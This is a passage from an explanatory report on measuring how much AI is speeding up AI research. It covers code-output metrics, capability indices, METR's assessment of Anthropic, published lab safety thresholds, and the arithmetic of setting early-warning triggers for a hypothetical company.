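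Nate Rush, who also works at METR, thinks Kwa gives these problems too little weight. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long, and that about half of what remains after correcting for that might be nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. He agrees that a labor speedup of 2 is plausible, but argues that "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully".

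The estimate may also be too low, because AI helps with more than code. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the labor speedup would be 3.2. The table shows the research speedup for each version, using Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 and holding experiment compute fixed.

| Assumption | Growth in useful code | Labor speedup | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work also 1.3 times as fast | 8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
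| All code counts equally | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's central estimate | – | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Code 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's discounts | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

None of these would set off Marram's trigger, but the highest is close enough that another quarter of growth could set it off, while the lowest is far from it. A company could narrow the range with data that outsiders lack. Marram, for example, could draw 200 merged changes at random, have engineers from other teams judge whether each was needed, and have them rewrite a few by hand to see how much shorter they become. It could also check how many scripts produced a result that anyone later used.

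### Estimating the hours behind a change

Lines of code are a poor guide to effort, since renaming a variable can alter 500 lines in a minute while a subtle 60-line fix can take a day. Language models can read the changes and estimate how long each would have taken by hand. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts of coding-agent sessions by seven of its technical staff in January. It compared the estimates with the time the staff had spent and found time savings of a factor of about 1.5 to 13. But these factors apply only to tasks given to the agent, so they are not speedups for the whole job.

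Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It studied 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. For each code change, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to produce exactly the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, divided it evenly among the days the contributor had worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day. It then counted the days with more than 24 hours' worth of work, which nobody could have done by hand in one day.

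| Quarter | Working days studied | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The headline rise from 2% to 8% in a year depends on only two such days in the first quarter. The rise from the later quarters of 2025 to 2026 is better evidence because it involves hundreds of days and appears in both columns. It also coincides with the steepest growth in Anthropic's code.

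Even so, the estimated hours are only an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or found a simpler design (task substitution). If an engineer uses AI to merge a change that would take 30 hours by hand, but would otherwise have settled for a six-hour version, AI has saved at most six hours of work plus whatever the extra features are worth.

The bound also depends on the judges' estimates being right. The judges ranked changes in nearly the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR had found its model's estimates to be within a factor of two or three of human ones, but METR used full transcripts, so that check does not apply to Epoch's method. Epoch also had to infer working days from when contributors saved their changes, so someone who worked for a week and saved everything on Friday would appear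 to have done it all in one day.

Marram could avoid that last problem by using its own agent logs and calendars. It would do better to watch the trend in the estimated hours than to set a threshold on them. It should also keep the same judges throughout, because switching to a newer judge that gave estimates 1.5 times as high could make research seem to accelerate suddenly.

### Tracking time, compute and spending

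Most of these records concern code, but a trigger concerns research as a whole. In a March 2026 report for the research organization GovAI, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, four of which describe how a company divides its people, time and money.

| Metric | Sign of automation | Ease of starting | How it could mislead a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | People spend less time on research tasks and more on directing and checking AI | Moderate: needs tracking software and privacy rules | A change of company priorities can shift hours without any help from AI |
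| Compute distribution | More compute goes to running agents inside the company | Moderate to high: companies already track compute closely | Efficient agents need less compute, so the share can fall as they do more |
| Capital share | Compute takes up more of research spending | High: the accounts already contain it | A large training run or a rise in chip prices has the same effect |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers do the same work | Moderate to high: personnel records already contain it | People may become more valuable before full automation, so hiring can rise |

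Capital share is the easiest measure to calculate, but it would be a poor trigger on its own. Suppose Marram spends $50 million a year on research staff and $150 million on research compute, so its capital share is 75%. If it doubles its compute to train a larger model, the share rises to 86% with no new automation. If compute prices halve instead, the share falls to 60%, even if agents are taking over more of the work. Comparing staff costs only with the cost of running agents would remove much of this distortion. OpenAI's November report includes such a comparison, along with data on how researchers spend their time.

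Headcount would be just as unreliable a signal. While people are still the bottleneck, a company has good reason to hire more researchers, because each one can direct many agents. A trigger based on falling headcount might fire only after AI no longer needed human direction. Marram should still collect headcount by team, because it needs to know how many people work on safety before it can raise their share.

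Compute distribution is a better place to start. A company that labels each job on its cluster can separate agents from experiments and training runs, which shows whether more experiments came from faster researchers or from more compute. If the labels also mark safety work, they show how much agent labor and experiment compute goes to safety. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use of models with customer use, so that ordinary business growth doesn't look like automation.

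Time allocation takes more effort to measure but would add the most to Kwa's model. His result depends on how much time researchers spent coding before AI and, at higher multiples, on how much they spend now. Chan and colleagues propose software in which an AI system classifies what is on a researcher's screen, with categories for writing code, designing experiments, prompting agents and reviewing their output. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and the recorded time wouldn't show whether judging a result now takes more thought in fewer minutes. Staff may also object to having their screens monitored. Weekly totals by team would be enough for a trigger and wouldn't expose any individual's day.

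All of these records are more likely to be distorted once they can trigger a decision to move people off the next model. Marram's managers could not easily hide a month of merged code, but they could redefine what counts as code, move agent use to a tool that the logs don't cover, or relabel capabilities experiments as safety work. Even OpenAI's published figures, which no trigger depends on, cover most but not all of its agent use because its tools change so quickly. Marram would have to fix its definitions in advance, calculate at least one reading under both the old and new definitions whenever one changes, and give the auditor the raw logs instead of a summary.

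Chan and colleagues warn that many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened, and that a small change in them can accompany a large change in the pace of research. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work in almost no time, the whole project goes ten times as fast, and if AI does 95%, it goes 20 times as fast. AI's recorded share would rise by only five percentage points while the pace of research doubled.

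## Measuring whether AI progress itself has sped up

A company can avoid these problems and estimate progress speedup directly by measuring the models its research produces instead of the work that goes into them. To do this, it needs a score it can use to compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, and a way to distinguish a change of pace from one unusually good model.

### Building a capability index

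No single benchmark covers a long enough period. New models answer nearly every question correctly on benchmarks that were hard in 2024, and the models of 2024 would have scored close to zero on the benchmarks that are hard now. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. Models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark show how much the two differ in difficulty, and a chain of such overlaps allows the oldest models to be compared with the newest.

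The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Then

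chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce the known scores. If the discrimination *a* is 0.1 for every question, a model with an ability of 150 correctly answers 73% of questions at difficulty 140, 50% at 150 and 27% at 160. A few benchmark scores can place a model roughly on the scale, so no model has to be run on every benchmark.

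Easy tests don't distinguish well between strong models. On questions of difficulty 120, a model with an ability of 150 scores 95% and one with an ability of 160 scores 98%, a gap that a few wrongly marked answers could hide. Most of the benchmarks Anthropic used for Mythos Preview were too easy for the model, so its index score had wide error bars.

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests appear in both sets, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. To estimate the error, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. But Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include in the collection, and resampling the same collection can't resolve that.

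The scale also has no natural unit, so going from 150 to 160 may take more or less research than going from 140 to 150. If gains took less research higher on the scale, a company working at a constant pace would appear to accelerate. The best evidence against this is that Anthropic's scores rose in nearly a straight line until Mythos Preview.

### Fitting a trend and a break point

To calculate a progress speedup, an analyst keeps only the models that beat all their predecessors and plots their scores by date. The analyst then picks a break point, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

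Suppose Marram releases a model every four months, and the first four score 100, 105, 110 and 115, a slope of 15 points a year. The fifth scores 125, a rise of 10 points in four months, or 30 points a year, so the slope ratio is 2. Marram may now be improving its models twice as fast, or it may have had one breakthrough worth five extra points and then returned to its old pace. The table follows both possibilities. In each, the later line starts at the fourth model (month 12) and passes as close as possible to the scores of the models after it.

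| Month | Score if the pace doubled | Slope ratio | Score after a one-off jump | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 125 | 2.0 | 125 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 135 | 2.0 | 130 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 145 | 2.0 | 135 | 1.4 |

At month 16 the two cases are identical. By month 20 they differ by five points, which is still a small gap if each score is uncertain by two or three points. Marram would have to wait until about month 24 to be reasonably sure which case had happened.

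### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic was in much the same position as Marram at month 16 when it published its first slope ratios in April 2026. It tried a break point at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The larger ratio is much less trustworthy, because the line after the break covers only about two months and one new model.

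Anthropic also checked whether the bend remained after removing groups of benchmarks and models. It recalculated the index as of each earlier release to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of the models up to Opus 4.6, or about five months of extra progress at that trend's 13.6 points a year. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above the trend, within the normal error, which made the jump look like a one-off. But Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview can have had little part in building it. The two may also differ in size. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, treats Mythos as a larger model family than Opus, and a company that starts releasing a larger size of model can get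 a jump even if its research is no faster.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, so Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold in its policy. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the gains it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic conceded that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. It also cited the staff claims of major AI contributions that had turned out to be smaller on inspection, and its estimate that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the overall pace of progress.

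Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the research that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own contribution could only show up in its successors. Greenblatt replied, in his post for Redwood Research, that a gain caused by weaker models would make the outlook more worrying. If Opus 4.5 and its contemporaries had already doubled the pace, a much stronger model should raise it further, and the published ratio would already be too low. The timing is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the jump, but it is not evidence that AI as a whole contributed little. Anthropic relied on its interviews for that claim.

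### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn Anthropic had built enough new models for a better test, and it let METR carry one out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

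METR placed the break in October 2025 and compared the pace since then with the pace from March 2024.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Slope ratio for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Slope ratio under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Slope ratio with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of the progress speedup | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
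| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

Scores for unreleased models made the biggest difference. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only in a jump at Mythos Preview. That is hard to argue once the internal models are included, because their scores rose further above the old trend. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card.

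A one-time jump may still explain part of the 1.9 figure. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points quite well. This was an informal exercise on a handful of points, but it matters for a trigger because a jump doesn't raise the rate of progress afterward. On this interpretation, the current progress speedup would be about 1.6.

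There are two possible explanations for the lower ratio for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its scores have since caught up with its models' true ability and 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. That would have inflated the scores that set the earlier pace, and 1.9 would be closer to the truth for Anthropic. Testing old models from several companies on new, secret questions could help decide between these explanations, since nobody could have tuned a model to those questions.

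METR's overall judgment of about 2 applies only to well-specified tasks and draws on more than the index, including evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's. The two speedups could differ greatly. In April, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found none in the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML that allows five attempts at writing working code without outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data.

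Even so, METR's result is strong evidence that something changed. Greenblatt had been one of the more skeptical forecasters because his estimates of labor speedup were low. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's main interval lies entirely above that range.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled once before, with little help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. People invented these methods, so a slope ratio near 2 is not by itself a sign of a feedback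 loop. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that earlier acceleration, and the new acceleration is in addition to it.

Several other causes could produce the same bend, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Scores rise with the compute used to train each model | Compute records for each model |
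| More experiment compute | Staff run more or larger experiments, even where agents help little | Cluster logs, compared between teams |
| More or better researchers | Progress follows hiring, with a delay | Personnel records |
| A new human idea | One jump, then the old slope | Interviews, and small models trained with and without the idea |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Gains on familiar tests that disappear on new ones | Secret tests written after training |
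| AI help with research | Progress speeds up further as the tools improve | Randomized trials, and records of who found each improvement and how |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. That explanation was plausible, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had forecast faster progress in 2026 partly because companies were about to scale up training compute. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

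The 80% is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". Most of AI's effect must therefore come from making people faster, and people also need compute to test their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's figure gives AI too much credit for this reason. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more experiment compute to match. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%, and concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating research compute. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this argument, since a company can expand its experiments without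 growing its final training runs any faster.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count the speedup. Suppose labor speedup and experiment compute have both risen 2.5-fold beyond the old trend. By Greenblatt's formula, research would go 2.5 times as fast, just enough to double overall progress. The labor speedup from AI alone would make research 1.66 times as fast, and the extra compute alone would make it 1.51 times as fast.

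| How AI's share is counted | Research speedup without AI's help | With AI's help | AI's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI added before the extra compute | 1.00 | 1.66 | 44% |
| AI added after the extra compute | 1.51 | 2.50 | 66% |

Neither order is more correct, because each input makes the other more useful. If the company bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, it could even be right to count the whole gain as an effect of AI, because the feedback loop would run partly through the company's spending.

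Such differences could decide whether a trigger fires. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.8. Greenblatt's formula converts this to a research speedup of 2.2, above Marram's threshold of 2. If AI accounts for half of the rise, the progress speedup is 1.5 and the research speedup is 1.75, below the threshold. Uncertainty about the pace of progress matters even more. With AI's share fixed at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to research speedups from about 1.4 to 3.4.

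A company could estimate AI's share more precisely by recording, for every improvement to a model, how much it helped, who had the idea, and how much longer the work would have taken without agents. Anthropic's interviews about Mythos Preview were a step in this direction, but researchers' memories of how much AI helped can be wrong in the same ways as their survey answers. Notes made at the time, together with agent logs, would be more reliable.

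### How late the measurement arrives

Anthropic considers measuring overall acceleration useful mainly for ruling out acceleration driven by AI. It argues that if progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up much. This holds only if nothing else has slowed progress at the same time. A company might lose key researchers or run short of new ideas just as agents start to help, leaving the rate of progress unchanged. The measurement also covers only existing models, which reflect research done months earlier.

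Marram's releases show how much this delay can matter. Suppose that new tools double its pace of progress at month 12, and that each model includes only improvements found at least two months before its release. The model released in month 16 includes only two months of progress at the doubled pace and scores 122.5. The next two score 132.5 and 142.5. The slope ratio is therefore 1.5 at month 16, 1.7 at month 20 and 1.8 at month 24, although the true progress speedup has been 2 since month 12. If Marram waited for a ratio of 1.7, it would act eight months after the change, by which time it would have made progress that would have taken 16 months at the old pace.

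Anthropic's published estimates took longer to settle. In April, the range from 1.86 to 4.28 fit either a jump or a lasting change. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's figure of 1.9 appeared in November, 13 months after the break it describes. In the year to October, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace.

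Testing unreleased models shortens the wait, as METR's assessment showed. A company could get an even earlier signal by measuring improvements one at a time. Cotra notes that Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as multiplying the compute used for training. A researcher can estimate a multiplier within days by training two small models, one with the improvement and one without. If Marram's multipliers began to accumulate twice as fast, it could notice this before training a full-size model with them. Some gains on small models disappear at full size, so Marram would still need finished models to check the estimates. Outsiders would also struggle to verify them, because multipliers are among a company's most valuable secrets. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not allow it to describe them.

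## Setting the threshold early enough

All of these measurements arrive late, so a company has to act at a lower speedup than the one it fears. How much lower depends on how fast the speedup is growing, how long the company takes to respond and how wrong its measurements might be. Published thresholds are a useful starting point, though they use different quantities and baselines.

### The published thresholds

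Davidson made an early proposal in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note Forethought published in March 2025. It covers software progress, which means gains from better algorithms, prompts and tools but not from more computing power. Davidson considers AI dangerous once it makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A company that used to halve its training compute requirements every year would then halve them every four months, an eightfold gain in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, except that the starting point would already be extremely capable. To leave some warning, he proposes that the company pause development at a speedup of 2 unless it has strong protections, such as security that can keep out a state's hackers.

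Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, sets the threshold at a doubling of the overall pace of progress. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI help, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

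The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for models that have made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

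| Threshold | Quantity and baseline | Level | Labor speedup needed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's warning | Software progress, against 2020–23 | 2 | 3.5 | Pause unless protections are in place |
| Davidson's danger level | Software progress, against 2020–23 | 3 | 7.4 | The pause should already have happened |
| Anthropic | Overall progress, against its best sustained pace without much AI help | 2 | 5.3 | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review |
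| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher, against 2024 | A mid-career engineer as assistant | Unclear | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time per model generation, against 2024 | One fifth | 34 | Halt development until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress, against historical rates | Substantially faster | Unclear | Stronger security, and a safety case for large internal use |
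| Google DeepMind, automation | The work of a whole research team | Full automation | Does not apply | Stricter security, and a safety case for large internal use |

The table's labor speedups come from Greenblatt's formulas with experiment compute held fixed. They treat all the baselines as equal, which makes Anthropic's threshold look earlier than it is. The 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 came mostly from human ideas. If Anthropic's own pace rose by as much, doubling its best pace without AI help would mean progressing 3.8 times as fast as before 2024. Davidson's baseline ends before that rise, so his warning would come considerably earlier than the table suggests.

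OpenAI's speed test for Critical would be met much later than Anthropic's doubling. If labor speedup doubled every six months, getting from 5.3 to 34 would take about 16 months, and the company would then have to wait several more months to show that the pace had lasted.

Only Davidson's note proposes how to divide AI labor after the threshold. He suggests that a company could commit to using more than twice as much internal computing power to run AI for alignment research as for capabilities research, though he is least sure about this measure.

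### How Anthropic's wording changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) defined the threshold in terms of effective compute, which multiplies the computing power used in training by the gains from better methods. The threshold would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew by as large a factor in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold from more compute, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the main training run. Meeting the threshold would therefore take growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year.

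Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February 24, dropped the figures and instead used the test of whether a model could make two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic (2026) later explained on its policy updates page that this could be read as doubling either the rate of capabilities progress or researchers' productivity. With Greenblatt's constants, doubling the rate of progress requires a labor speedup of 5.3, while doubling productivity requires a labor speedup of only 2.

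On April 2, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* based its threshold on progress in capabilities. Five days later the company published its staff poll on Mythos Preview, whose median answer of about 4 would have passed a productivity threshold of 2. In version 3.1's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. If compute kept tripling, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' progress in one. In this example, Anthropic's doubling of overall progress requires software progress to triple, which is Davidson's danger level.

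The July version made the threshold harder to meet. Version 3.1 had compared the pace of progress only with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. If new ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI brought it back up, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without making it faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating, so it added a comparison with its fastest past pace. It also required that the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, not just that it "could lead" to it.

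That change is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". It is less suitable for a speedup trigger. In the example, AI accounts for half the company's pace, so the company could move a great deal of AI labor to safety, but the July wording would not prompt it to move any.

The consequences of crossing the threshold also softened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the older policy had a binary trigger: past a certain capability, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 replaced this with more flexible responses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if competitors did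 not make similar commitments.

A company that can rewrite its threshold has the most reason to do so just before crossing it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects frontier companies to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Sometimes the change would be justified, since early wordings are often poor. Marram could allow for such changes by letting stricter wording take effect at once and looser wording only after six months.

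### Calculating the trigger level

Suppose labor speedup doubles every *T* months, and the company needs *d* months to detect that the speedup has reached the trigger level and finish responding. In that time the speedup grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). To finish before it reaches the danger level, the company should set

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−*d*/*T*) ÷ *m*,

where *m* is a margin for measurement error.

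If the danger level is a labor speedup of 10 and the speedup doubles during the six-month delay, the company has to begin at 5. If its measurements might be too low by a factor of 1.5, it could measure a speedup of 3.3 when the true value is 5, so it should set the trigger at about that lower level. That corresponds to a research speedup of 1.9, so Marram's threshold of 2 would be about right under these assumptions.

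The warning time, from when the trigger could fire until the speedup reaches the danger level, is *T* × log₂(danger level ÷ true speedup). A trigger set at a measured speedup of 3.3 gives 9.5 months of warning if the measurement is accurate, and six months if the true speedup is already 5.

The next table keeps the danger level at 10 and the margin at 1.5.

| Doubling time | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay | 12 months' delay |
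|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 3.3 | 1.7 | Below 1 |

A trigger level below 1 means that the company should have begun before AI gave it any speedup at all.

Six months is a realistic delay for Marram. If its true speedup passes the threshold just after a reading, the next reading is two months away, and the confirming one comes two months after that. Analysis might take another month, and moving staff takes one more. Real companies may be slower. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, in which the company disclosed in November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

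The delay is also longer if the response includes the safety research. If Marram's new safety staff needed another year to produce working protections, the total delay would be 18 months and the trigger level would be 0.8. With these numbers, no trigger can allow for a response longer than about 16 months. A speedup trigger therefore suits work that a company can finish quickly, such as tightening its monitoring, and slow safety projects have to start without waiting for the trigger.

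The doubling time is hard to estimate. Kwa's method of inferring labor speedup from code gives about 1.6 for Anthropic in late 2025 and 2.8 two quarters later, which implies a doubling time of seven months. The speedup reported by staff rose from 4 in March to about 12 in October, which would be a doubling every four and a half months if the two figures are comparable. Future doublings could be faster if the feedback loop strengthens. If the doubling time in the example fell from six months to three just as the speedup reached 5, the speedup would be 20 by the time the company had responded. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, so a company should not count on doublings slowing down.

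The danger level is even less certain. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's labor speedup may already be about 10. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two judgments are compatible because the danger of a speedup comes mostly from the models it leads to, if nobody has had time to test or protect them. A company with good monitoring and security could accept a higher danger level than one without them. Davidson's danger level corresponds to a labor speedup of about 7.4, which would lower the trigger in the example from 3.3 to 2.5.

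The numbers in the formula must all refer to the same quantity, either labor speedup or research speedup. When labor speedup doubles every six months, research speedup takes about 11 months to double, because labor is only one of its inputs. A labor speedup of 10 corresponds to a research speedup of 3.5, and a margin of 1.5 on labor corresponds to only 1.25 on research. A company that combined the research danger level with the labor doubling time and margin would set its trigger at a research speedup of 1.2 instead of the correct 1.9.

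### False alarms and late alarms

Lowering the trigger level makes a late alarm less likely and a false alarm more likely. At Marram, a false alarm would cut the share of labor and experiment compute that goes to capabilities research from 80% to 50%. Capabilities research would then run at about five eighths of its normal pace. If managers noticed the mistake and reversed the shift after four months, Marram would have lost about a month and a half of capabilities progress and gained some extra safety research. The loss could still hurt Marram commercially if a rival released a better model in the meantime, and after two or three false alarms managers might stop acting on the trigger.

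A late alarm is harder to undo. In the earlier example, if Marram responded three months later than planned, its labor speedup would be 14 instead of 10 by the time it finished. It would also have newer models to secure and less time before the next ones. In the worst case, its AI systems would already have helped build successors with flaws that nobody had caught.

If a late alarm does *k* times as much harm as a false one, the company should act once the probability that it has passed the relevant level exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). How far this lowers the measured speedup that triggers action depends on how precise the measurement is. METR put Anthropic's progress speedup at about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible. Suppose a company's measurements have that much error, and it wants to act when its true progress speedup reaches 2. The table treats the range from 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval and compares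 it with an interval half as wide on a logarithmic scale.

| Cost of a late alarm, compared with a false one | Probability at which to act | Trigger reading, error like METR's | Trigger reading, half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 30 times | 3% | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Uncertainty lowers the trigger only because a late alarm is worse than a false one. If a company considered false alarms worse, the same uncertainty would be a reason to wait. The company should therefore write down how much worse it considers a late alarm before it takes a reading, so that the reading doesn't influence its judgment. The table also gives the company a reason to pay for better measurement, because if a late alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, halving the error lets the company continue as normal until its reading is 1.7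 instead of 1.5.

The same range becomes much wider when the company converts it to labor speedup. Progress speedups of 1.3, 2 and 3 correspond to labor speedups of about 2, 5.3 and 12, so the upper end is 2.3 times the middle value instead of 1.5 times. If Marram had only this kind of measurement and wanted to cover the whole range, it would need a margin of 2.3 in the formula, which would lower the trigger level from 3.3 to 2.1.

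Requiring a long run of evidence also helps avoid false alarms, but it can delay the warning. Davidson's main warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, so that one lucky breakthrough is less likely to trigger it. If the pace jumped straight from normal to three times normal, his danger level, this test would take nine months to trigger. He allows a shorter test, one year's worth of progress in six months, when AI is very likely to be the cause. In the same scenario, it would trigger after three months. If the speedup doubles every six months, saving those six months gives as much extra warning as halving the trigger level.

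### Ability tests as an earlier signal

A company can test a new model's abilities in the week it finishes training, before anyone has used the model for research. Speedup shows up only after staff have learned what to delegate, and progress speedup only after the company has built another model. Ability tests could therefore warn of a sudden jump, which no speedup measurement can do. If one new model raised Marram's labor speedup from 3 to 12 within a month, speedup would pass the danger level before the next measurement.

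Davidson proposes such a test as a second warning sign. It might consist of ten AI research tasks, chosen so that a model that can't do five of them on its own is very unlikely to make software progress three times as fast. The test doesn't have to predict the speedup, because if a model passes, the company pauses and investigates further. A small number of employees use the model in a randomized trial and answer a survey. If the company then decides to go ahead, it reviews the decision every month for six months and prepares a harder test.

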